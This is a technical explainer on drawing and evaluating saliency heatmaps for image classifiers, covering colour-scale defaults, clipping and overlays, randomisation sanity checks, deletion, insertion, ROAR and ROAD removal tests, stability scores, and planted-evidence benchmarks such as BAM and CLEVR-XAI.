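Signed scores need a colour scale that is neutral at zero. The default scale in *Visualizing Results*, a guide to drawing heatmaps with the relevance propagation library Zennit, runs from blue through white to red. White marks the middle of the scale, so it means zero only if the scale extends equally far above and below zero. For example, with scores of −4, 1, 2 and 100, a scale that runs from the lowest score to the highest puts white at 48. The scores 1 and 2 then appear deep blue, like −4, although they support the class.

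Colours also have no agreed meaning. Zennit uses red for positive scores by default, while Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library, uses red for negative scores and green for positive ones. People with the most common kinds of colour blindness have trouble telling red from green.

A popular colour scale called jet runs from blue for the least important pixels through green to red for the most important. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) points out that when jet is laid over a photograph, its colours interfere with those of the photograph, and the unimportant regions remain visible and can draw the eye. The paper therefore also tested maps that blur the unimportant regions, much as our vision is blurred away from the centre.

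### Outlines that come from the photograph

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply gradients by pixel values, or by their difference from a baseline. This makes maps look sharper, but the sharpness can come from the photograph. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient is 0.5 for all of them. The gradient map is flat, but gradient times input gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which has an edge where the photograph has one.

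The static detector from an earlier section is an extreme case. Its gradient at each pixel is randomly +1 or −1, so the absolute value of gradient times input is the pixel's own value, and the heatmap is a perfect copy of the photograph. A viewer would see a zebra and might conclude that the model had recognised one, though the detector responds only to invisible static. Adebayo and colleagues describe a similar case, a linear model with random weights, where the gradient looks like white noise but Integrated Gradients returns a noisy version of the photograph.

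Multiplying by the input is still valid. As *SmoothGrad* acknowledges, a pixel's contribution to the score in a linear model is its weight times its input value. But outlines in the resulting heatmap are not evidence that the model uses outlines.

Some displays multiply the scores by the photograph again. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017) used the attributions as a soft window over the image, so that the photograph shows through where the scores are high. Captum has a similar mode, which multiplies each pixel by its scaled score. A black pixel stays black whatever its score, and even a plain gradient map then shows the photograph's outlines.

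### Enlarging a small map

Grad-CAM often produces only 7 by 7 scores, which a program must stretch over 224 by 224 pixels. If each score were drawn as a plain block, it would fill a square 32 pixels wide, and the map would look coarse. Programs usually interpolate between the scores instead, which fills the map with values the network never computed. For example, if one cell has a score of 1 and its neighbours have 0, a pixel 8 places to the right of the cell's centre gets 0.75 and one 16 places away gets 0.5.

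The result is a smooth spot with a clear peak at the centre of the cell, wherever in the cell the evidence lies. If an ear fills one corner of the cell, the spot may be brightest on the cheek. The rounded edges also make the spot seem to follow the shape of the animal's head, although only 49 numbers determine the whole map.

### Laying the map over the photograph

Because a heatmap is hard to match to the photograph when drawn separately and obscures it when drawn on top, the usual compromise is to overlay the map at half transparency. This can make very different scores look the same. If the map runs from black for a score of zero to white for the top score, the top score over a black pixel gives a brightness of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and a score of zero over a white pixel gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Using a coloured map over a grey copy of the photograph mostly solves this, but removes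 the photograph's own colours.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues prefer outlines, which leave the photograph visible. Their program fills small holes in the map, deletes stray specks, groups the remaining pixels into connected patches, and draws a border round the patches with the highest total scores. On 51 retinal images, the ophthalmologists preferred outlines to the clipped maps by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 judgements that favoured the clipped maps, the doctors said the outlines had missed important features. Deleting specks probably caused this, since some signs of the disease are tiny dots.

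### What the libraries do by default

Many users leave these choices to the library's defaults. In its June 2026 code, Captum by default sums the colour channels, takes absolute values, clips, and draws the result in shades of blue without a colour bar. Seldon's Alibi Explain also defaults to absolute values and the same clipping setting. TruLens' *Visualization Methods*, as it stood in 2024, describes a default that blurs the attributions, keeps only positive ones and masks those below a threshold. The same negative evidence could therefore look like strong evidence in a Captum or Alibi Explain heatmap and be missing from a TruLens one.

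Captum's 2% clipping setting is a share of the total attribution, not of the pixels. In the fireboat picture, where 500 pixels held 7.7% of the total, it would clip at most 130 pixels. By comparison, clipping at the 99th percentile flattens about 10,000 pixels in a million-pixel image. With the four scores, Captum's rule clips nothing because the score of 100 makes up 93% of the total magnitude, so the map shows only one pixel, which is the problem clipping should prevent.

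The code warns users when it divides by a number very close to zero, because the picture would then make negligible scores look strong. But the colour bar, if turned on, shows the scaled values, so users can't tell from it how many points of the logit a colour represents.

### How the display changes what people see

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested whether the way a map is drawn affects how people judge it. They showed Grad-CAM maps to three groups of 30 people, as plain masks to one group, contour lines to another and heatmaps to the third. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw nine versions of one map with different cut-offs and picked any that captured the object in the photograph well.

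The type of display made no significant difference by itself, but it mattered more as the map's overlap with the object increased. For every 0.1 increase in overlap, people accepted about 0.8 more versions with heatmaps or contours and only 0.4 more with masks. Zhao and colleagues think people use the shading to discount weak regions, which a mask shows as strongly as the rest.

People also accepted more versions of maps that covered too much (3.59 out of nine on average) than of maps that covered too little (2.41). They favoured higher cut-offs, which shrink the highlighted area, when a map covered too much, and lower ones when it covered too little. An author can therefore make a poorly placed map look better matched to the object by adjusting the cut-off for each image.

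These participants judged whether a map matched an object, not what the model had done. Zhao and colleagues argue that the first judgement influences the second, so a person who sees a map covering a beagle may assume the model predicted "beagle" when it predicted "grass". This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

### What a caption must state

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. It covers the question (such as which model output the scores explain and which baseline they are measured against), the method (such as the path and number of samples) and the evidence that the scores are faithful. One item is for authors to state how they drew the scores, including what counts as a feature and whether they took absolute values of the scores or normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured them.

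They present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and it is easy to leave out details when following it. In their own example checklist for an image classifier, they give the baseline, the path and the number of steps, but for this item they state only that the attribution is at pixel level. The item also doesn't cover enlargement or transparency. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues add that the label should name the class and give the model's score for it.

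A caption that meets these requirements can still be short:

> This heatmap shows Integrated Gradients scores, computed in 200 steps, for the "zebra" logit, which is 12 for the photograph and 0 for the black baseline. Each pixel has one score, the sum over its colour channels with signs kept. Red supports "zebra", blue opposes it, and white is zero. Colours reach full strength at 0.004 points in either direction, which clips 1% of pixels. The map is not smoothed or enlarged, and it is drawn half transparent over a grey copy of the photograph.

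## Testing heatmaps by randomising the model or removing pixels

A good caption explains how a heatmap was computed and drawn, but it doesn't show that the map reflects what the model does. We have no correct map to compare it with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew which inputs mattered to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate their importance.

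A heatmap can look right and still misrepresent the model. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the model at all. A faithful map can also look wrong, and Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) note in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that it may tell a doctor little if the model relies on something other than the disease. Researchers therefore test heatmaps indirectly, by altering the model or the image and checking whether the map and the prediction respond as they should.

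### Random weights and random labels

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the network should change when random numbers replace those weights. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of the top layer, which computes the logits, and drew the map again. They then repeated this for each layer below, until no trained weights remained. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others. They tested an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

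They compared each new map with the original using four measures:

- the rank correlation of the absolute scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated;
- the rank correlation of the signed scores;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch;
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

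The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, so a viewer could mistake the map of a largely random network for that of a trained one. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar. But the correlation between the rankings by signed value fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

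In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a method gives the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map can't be explaining how images relate to their classes, such as how CT scans relate to diagnoses.

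Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also changed in this test. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many scores changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained.

### How an untrained network can produce an outline

As the last section showed, multiplying the gradient by pixel values copies part of the photograph's outline into the heatmap. But even the plain gradient of an untrained convolutional network can follow edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a single-filter network that applies a ReLU to the filter's outputs and sums the results.

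A one-dimensional version is enough to see why. Suppose the filter has the random weights 0.5 and −0.8 and slides along four pixels with values 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2:

| Pair of pixels | Filter output | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 1, 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | −0.06 | 0 |

Only the middle pair activates the ReLU, so the gradient is 0.5 for the second pixel, −0.8 for the third and 0 for the other two. The map marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suggested that the architecture strongly shapes what the lower layers represent, and that these layers dominate the maps.

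Nie and colleagues, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, found in a theoretical analysis that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. This would explain why its heatmaps look so clean and why they change little when the model's weights are randomised.

### Shared zeros and lost signs

Sundararajan and Taly argued that the workshop paper had made Integrated Gradients look worse than it is, partly because of the lost signs and partly because of black pixels. About 80% of an MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score exactly 0 for every network, trained or not. Two maps that share that many zeros have a rank correlation of about 0.98, even if their other scores are unrelated.

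Without the black pixels, the correlation between the absolute scores dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomised. It dropped no further because both heatmaps are still multiplied by the same image. Two random lists of numbers, each multiplied by the same image of a digit, have an average correlation of 0.424. When the scores kept their signs, the correlation fell to 0.0 even with the black pixels included.

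This is a good defence of the numbers that Integrated Gradients produces, but a weaker defence of the heatmaps, because many programs drop the numbers' signs by default. Sundararajan and Taly claim only that the randomisation results don't show the method to be untrustworthy, not that they have shown it to be trustworthy.

### Tests that depend on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in randomisation tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network can respond only to the digit, which is also what a trained network should use. The two networks' heatmaps may therefore look alike even if the explanation method is sensitive to the model. Many ImageNet photographs also show one centred object.

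They designed tasks on which trained and untrained networks ought to differ. In one, they combined an image from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by the image from the first group. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted both images when the network was untrained, and only the espresso after fine-tuning. In another task, half the MNIST digits had their lower half removed, and the network had to identify which ones. Here, too, the trained network's map clearly differed from the untrained one's.

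The evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation isn't always independent of the model. This may not help someone who uses it on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where the maps hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they worry that a carefully designed randomisation test is so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

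### Why noise gets the best score

Adebayo and colleagues used randomisation as a pass-or-fail test, but many researchers went further and ranked methods by how much their heatmaps changed when the model was randomised. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that this ranking favours methods with noisy heatmaps.

SSIM contains a factor that depends on how two maps vary together within a patch. Leaving out small constants, it is

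2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps and σ_AB is their covariance. If both variances are 1, maps with a covariance of 0.6 get a value of 0.6. If a method ignores the network and returns fresh random numbers each time, the expected covariance is 0, so the value is close to 0, the best possible score. Plain gradients of deep networks behave rather like noise, which helps to explain why they do so well.

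A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are random. Binder and colleagues give several reasons:

- If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, whatever the upper layers do. It should score about 0 before and after.
- In a network with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer. If 5 of a logit's 6 points arrive that way, a faithful map must still account for those 5.
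- Strong activations tend to dominate even with random weights. Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 1, each multiplied by a random weight from the same bell curve. When the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the weaker one exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

After every layer above the twelfth in a VGG-16 network was randomised, the LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish as relevant and the surface of a lake as irrelevant.

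The ranking from the randomisation test also conflicted with the results of a test that blurs parts of the image. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

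Binder and several colleagues helped to invent LRP, so they have an interest in this result, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on that interest. They recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their reasons for expecting some similarity between maps before and after randomisation are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, because its maps stayed the same even after every layer was randomised.

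### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests change the image and leave the model as it is. *Deletion* removes regions from highest score to lowest and plots the model's output after each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. *Insertion* starts from an empty image and restores the regions in the same order, so the output should rise quickly if the map is faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues popularised these curves. The usual summary is the area under each curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

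Take a photograph with four regions, an ear, an eye, a sofa and a wall. The model's probability for "dog" is 0.1 for an empty image, and the ear and the eye each add 0.4. Two maps that rank the regions differently then get these results:

| Ranking | Output as regions disappear | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, eye, sofa, wall | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sofa, ear, wall, eye | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

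The ranking that puts the ear and the eye first does better on both tests, as it should. But a real network's output may also depend on whatever replaces the removed pixels.

Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was therefore still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

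### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this finding. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the heatmaps.

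They applied ROAR to 18 variants of heatmap methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. ROAR and a companion test, which keeps the pixels ranked most important instead of removing them, produced 540 altered datasets. They trained five networks on each, about 2,700 in all.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random choice of pixels on all three datasets and at every level of removal. They also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did worse than random too, and applying it to plain gradients or Integrated Gradients made them worse.

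Two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Suppose that in two noisy copies, one pixel has gradients of 3 and −3 and another has 1 and 1:

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 9 | 1 |
| VarGrad | 9 | 0 |

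The squared version and the variance both give a high score to a pixel whose gradient is large but keeps changing sign, while SmoothGrad gives it a score near zero. Squaring alone, without noisy copies, made the basic methods slightly better than random. Their poor results may therefore be partly due to the treatment of negative scores.

Hooker and colleagues also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. This probably matters a great deal, because a new network can largely infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR.

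An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, and its own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM. After smoothing, InputIBA's maps did about as well as Grad-CAM's. For Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and Deep SHAP, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

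### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the heatmaps explain. In the earlier example of cats with red patches and dogs with blue ones, a perfect heatmap would highlight the patch. But a new network trained without the patches would learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy might be barely lower than the original network's, and then the perfect heatmap would get a poor ROAR score.

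Their own demonstration has a similar weakness. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which contained information about the label, and fitted a linear model. Then they removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, which made a bad ranking seem good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed all 12 uninformative inputs.

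However, the original model does use those 12 uninformative inputs to help cancel a strong noise signal that all 16 inputs share. Similarly, if one microphone records speech and traffic and another records only traffic, the second recording is useless alone but helps subtract the traffic from the first. Blanking the second recording spoils the result, so a map that gives it a high score correctly reflects the model. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, not which inputs the original model uses.

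### When the hole reveals the class

Retraining can also make a good map score badly, because the new network can learn from where the pixels were removed. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and the test blacks it out. The new network still gets every answer right by using the position of the blacked-out area, so ROAR rates the map as useless.

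Rong and colleagues call this *class information leakage* and separate it from the information in the remaining pixels. If C is the class, M is the mask that marks the removed pixels and x′ is the filled image, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Knowing the side is worth one bit when left and right are equally likely. On a plain background, the terms are:

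| Term | Black fill | Fill that hides the hole |
|---|---|---|
| What the image adds about the class if the mask is known | 0 | 0 |
| Plus what the mask reveals about the class | 1 | 1 |
| Minus what the mask adds if the filled image is known | 0 | 1 |
| Equals what the filled image reveals about the class | 1 | 0 |

The new network should gain no information from the removed pixels, so the correct result is 0. With black fill, the mask is visible in the image, so the result includes the one bit of information the mask carries.

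Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), interpolates the removed pixels from their surroundings and adds some noise, which makes the hole harder to spot. Rong and colleagues found that with this fill they could skip the retraining without much effect on the results, cutting computation by up to 99%. The ranking of methods also became more consistent. In earlier tests, a method could do well when the most relevant pixels were removed first but badly when the least relevant were removed first.

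*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) used ROAD on satellite images of burn scars. These are five of its nine methods, where SSI is the paper's own method:

| Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.657 | 0.114 |
| RISE | 0.624 | 0.129 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.623 | 0.132 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.622 | 0.133 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.588 | 0.170 |

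All nine methods rank in the same order in both columns. But RISE, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP differ by less than the reported variability (about 0.01 in the first column and 0.006 in the second), so the order of these three means little.

ROAD is now a common compromise. *H-Sets* (2026), for instance, chose it because deletion and insertion shift the images away from the training data and ROAR takes a lot of computation. ROAD doesn't completely remove this shift, as *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* acknowledges, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD works only for images, because the fill relies on neighbouring pixels being alike.

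### One set of scans, four fills

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues tested how much the fill affects the ranking. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and ran deletion on 116 test scans in steps of 5%. Black and white fills used values far outside the normal range. Another fill used the darkest value in each scan. The last, attention masking, excludes the removed patches from the transformer's attention layers, so it needs no fill colour. Lower scores are better:

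| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM multiplies each inner activation by its own gradient where Grad-CAM averages the gradients. Grad-SAM and Gradient Attention Rollout combine attention weights with gradients.

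With black fill, HiResCAM looks no better than a random order, but with attention masking it is clearly better, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. With black fill, all the scores fall in a narrow band not far above one third, the score a model with no information would give each of three classes. This suggests that blacking out any few patches was enough to confuse the model.

The ranking of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout also changed with the removal method. Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead with black fill, Grad-CAM was ahead with white fill and the darkest value, and the two tied under attention masking. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM did better at insertion (0.637 against 0.621), while Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of deletion steps (0.110 against 0.117). The confidence intervals overlap in each of these comparisons, so the data don't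 show which method is better.

Part of Grad-CAM's success came from choosing the right class rather than the right place. When Poolpol and colleagues combined its maps for all three classes into one, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Raw attention maps are not specific to a class, so comparing them with ordinary Grad-CAM maps is unfair.

The model was right on only 57% of the test scans, and the study covers one task. But a test of faithfulness should work for a mediocre model too, because an explanation of a mediocre model still has to describe what the model does.

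### Patch size and the score to track

Poolpol and colleagues list two other choices that affect removal tests, though they didn't vary them. One is the size of the patches removed. Suppose four neighbouring pixels score 5, 0, 3 and 3. A test that removes single pixels starts with the 5. A test that removes pairs starts with the two 3s, because they average 3 while the first pair averages 2.5. Large patches therefore disadvantage a map with sharp, isolated peaks compared with a smoother one.

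The other choice is which class's score to record. For example, a model might wrongly call a malignant scan benign, with probabilities of 0.6 for "benign", 0.3 for "malignant" and 0.1 for "no lesion". A good map for "benign" marks the evidence behind that answer, and removing that evidence might change the probabilities to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The score for the predicted class falls by 0.4, so a test that records it would rate the map highly, but a test that records the true class would rate the same map as a failure because that score rises by 0.3. This choice matters more for models that make more mistakes.

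### Stability

Another common requirement is that similar images should have similar maps, but maps for deep networks often violate it. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey, it is well documented that deliberate changes to an image can produce almost any map while barely affecting the prediction. Poolpol and colleagues cite experiments in which the changes were too small to see. This is possible partly because a network's gradient can change abruptly where its output does not.

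Researchers measure stability in several ways. A score called *sensitivity* is the largest difference between an image's map and the maps of nearby training images that the model assigns to the same class. Other researchers add noise to the image or search for the small change that alters the map most.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that these scores mix up the weaknesses of the explanation method with those of the model. In one example, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the model misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the model's answer changes, a faithful map should change too, and that change shouldn't count against the method.

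They therefore count two images as similar only if their pixel values are close and their logits for the predicted class are nearly the same. They train a small generator for each image to produce similar images, and the stability score is the average distance between the heatmaps of these images and the heatmap of the original.

To compare the scores, they trained a good and a poor model on each of three datasets (with accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9% on CIFAR-10, for example). The sensitivity score ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good CIFAR-10 model and fourth on the poor one. On chest X-rays, it ranked guided backpropagation third on the good model and last on the poor one. The new score ranked the methods in the same order on both models for each dataset.

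A consistent order is reassuring but doesn't prove that the new score is right, because a score that didn't depend on the model would be consistent too. The new score, as defined, would also improve tenfold if a method divided all its attributions by ten.

Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness either, since a method that highlighted the centre of every picture would be perfectly stable. Kiourti and colleagues also measured *fidelity*, by removing random sets of pixels and checking whether the fall in the logit matched the sum of the removed pixels' scores. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less stable and had higher fidelity.

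### Disagreement among methods and among tests

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), the study that found rank correlations below 0.5. Of those interviewed, 84% said they encountered disagreeing explanations in their day-to-day work. The researchers hope for evaluation measures that would identify the reliable explanation in such cases.

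The existing measures often give conflicting results too. Guided backpropagation fails the original randomisation test but passes it on Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. It beats plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blur regions, but does worse than randomly chosen pixels in ROAR. Rong and colleagues cite a comparison by Tomsett and colleagues that found alarmingly low agreement among tests that don't involve retraining.

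In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of networks that label every pixel of a photograph with a class. A different method came first on each measure:

| Measure | Best method |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Masking the cells of a grid one at a time |
| Insertion | Gradients averaged over each feature map, as in Grad-CAM |
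| Stability under noise, blur and similar changes | Gradients multiplied cell by cell with the feature maps |

They found that insertion tended to favour broader maps and decided not to rank methods by it alone.

Two tests can disagree even when neither has a technical fault. Suppose the model in the four-region photograph gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if it sees the ear or the eye, and 0.1 if it sees neither:

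| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ear, sofa, wall, eye | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sofa, ear, eye, wall | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The ranking that starts with the ear scores better on insertion, because the ear alone is enough for the model to recognise the dog. The other ranking scores better on deletion, because following it removes both the ear and the eye sooner. A map therefore does well on insertion if it puts sufficient evidence first, and on deletion if it puts first everything that must be removed to change the prediction. A doctor who wants to see why a scan tested positive may need to find only one tumour, but a surgeon who has to remove the cause needs to find all of them.

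## Testing explanations against planted evidence and with users

Removal tests have no correct heatmap to compare with, and the images they alter can confuse the model. Researchers can avoid both problems by creating their own images and planting the evidence in a known place. A heatmap that highlights a different place is then wrong, provided the model uses the planted evidence. Most weaknesses of planted-evidence tests arise because the model might not use it.

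### Grids of four photographs

One simple test joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and draws a heatmap for each class in turn. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the right quarter, so a random map gets 0.25. Danese and colleagues made 500 such grids per classifier from ImageNet photographs. These are some of their results, including their own method, WaFR:

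| Method | Share in the right quarter |
|---|---|
| Random map | 0.250 |
| RISE | 0.280 |
| LIME | 0.627 |
| Occlusion | 0.655 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.846 |
| WaFR | 0.905 |

RISE probably does badly because of its high background scores, as on the industrial parts, though it may still rank the right quarter first.

A faithful map can also get a low score. If one photograph shows a zebra and another shows dry grassland, the grass may raise the zebra logit, and a faithful map would then give the grass some credit. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) avoids this problem with a test called DiFull, which passes each photograph separately through the network's spatial layers and gives each its own classification head. The zebra score then can't depend on the other three photographs, so any credit they get is a mistake. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via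 Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses both DiFull and DiPart, a more natural version that only partly controls the flow of information.

DiFull can catch an explanation that gives credit to a part of the input that the score does not depend on. Suppose each photograph fills one cell of the joined feature map, and a stripe channel has the value 2 for both the zebra and a striped sofa in another cell. The zebra score depends only on the zebra's cell, so its gradient is, say, 1 there and 0 in the other three cells, an average of 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by this average and gives 0.5 to both the zebra and the sofa. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 2 to the zebra and 0 to the sofa.

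This certainty requires rewiring the network, so DiFull tests the method on a network that nobody uses in practice.

### A dog that doesn't matter

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, left the network alone and controlled the training data instead. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every combination appears 1,000 times in their dataset, BAM. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. To check what each network used, they removed the scene or the object:

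| Test images | Accuracy, object network | Accuracy, scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on its scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the object network needs the object and the scene network doesn't. An explanation method should therefore give the object more credit in the object network. Yang and Kim compare the two networks because a method that gave every pixel a score of 0 would pass any test that only checked for low scores.

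They also trained ten networks to classify scenes, varying how many of the ten scene types contained dogs. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, the dog was a useful clue, and removing it cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scene types contained dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%. The credit that TCAV and Grad-CAM gave the dog closely followed this decline in its importance. The other methods' scores changed much less, and guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges throughout.

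In their most worrying test, they pasted a dog onto a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's logits were almost the same with or without it, though it still looked like a dog. Grad-CAM and plain gradients mostly assigned the dog little importance, but most of the other methods assigned that region much more importance in over 80% of the images.

Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, which may exaggerate the problem. If a patch of bamboo contributes 3 points, and the dog that covers it has positive scores totaling 10 and negative scores totaling −7, the region's total is still 3, but its positive part has risen from 3 to 10. However, many programs also hide negative scores by default, so their users would see the same misleading emphasis on the dog.

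### Questions about coloured shapes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-drawn pictures of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What colour is the small cube?" A different question about the same picture can make a different object relevant.

Arras and colleagues consider question answering a better test than ordinary classification because a question changes the processing inside the network. A classifier detects everything of interest in a picture and combines the results for each class only at the end, so they don't find it surprising when its heatmaps for two classes look alike.

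Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, each of which concerns one object. They measured how much of the credit fell on that object, and how much fell on any object rather than on the background:

| Method | Share on the right object | Share on any object |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 |
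| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients almost never assigns credit to the background, but it assigns about a quarter of its credit to the wrong objects, an error that a test with one object per picture would not have detected.

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the correct answers. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 instead of 0.71. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the noise and sample settings its inventors recommend. An auditor with a real classifier has no correct answers to tune on. Samek, one of those colleagues, also helped to invent relevance propagation, the method that scored highest.

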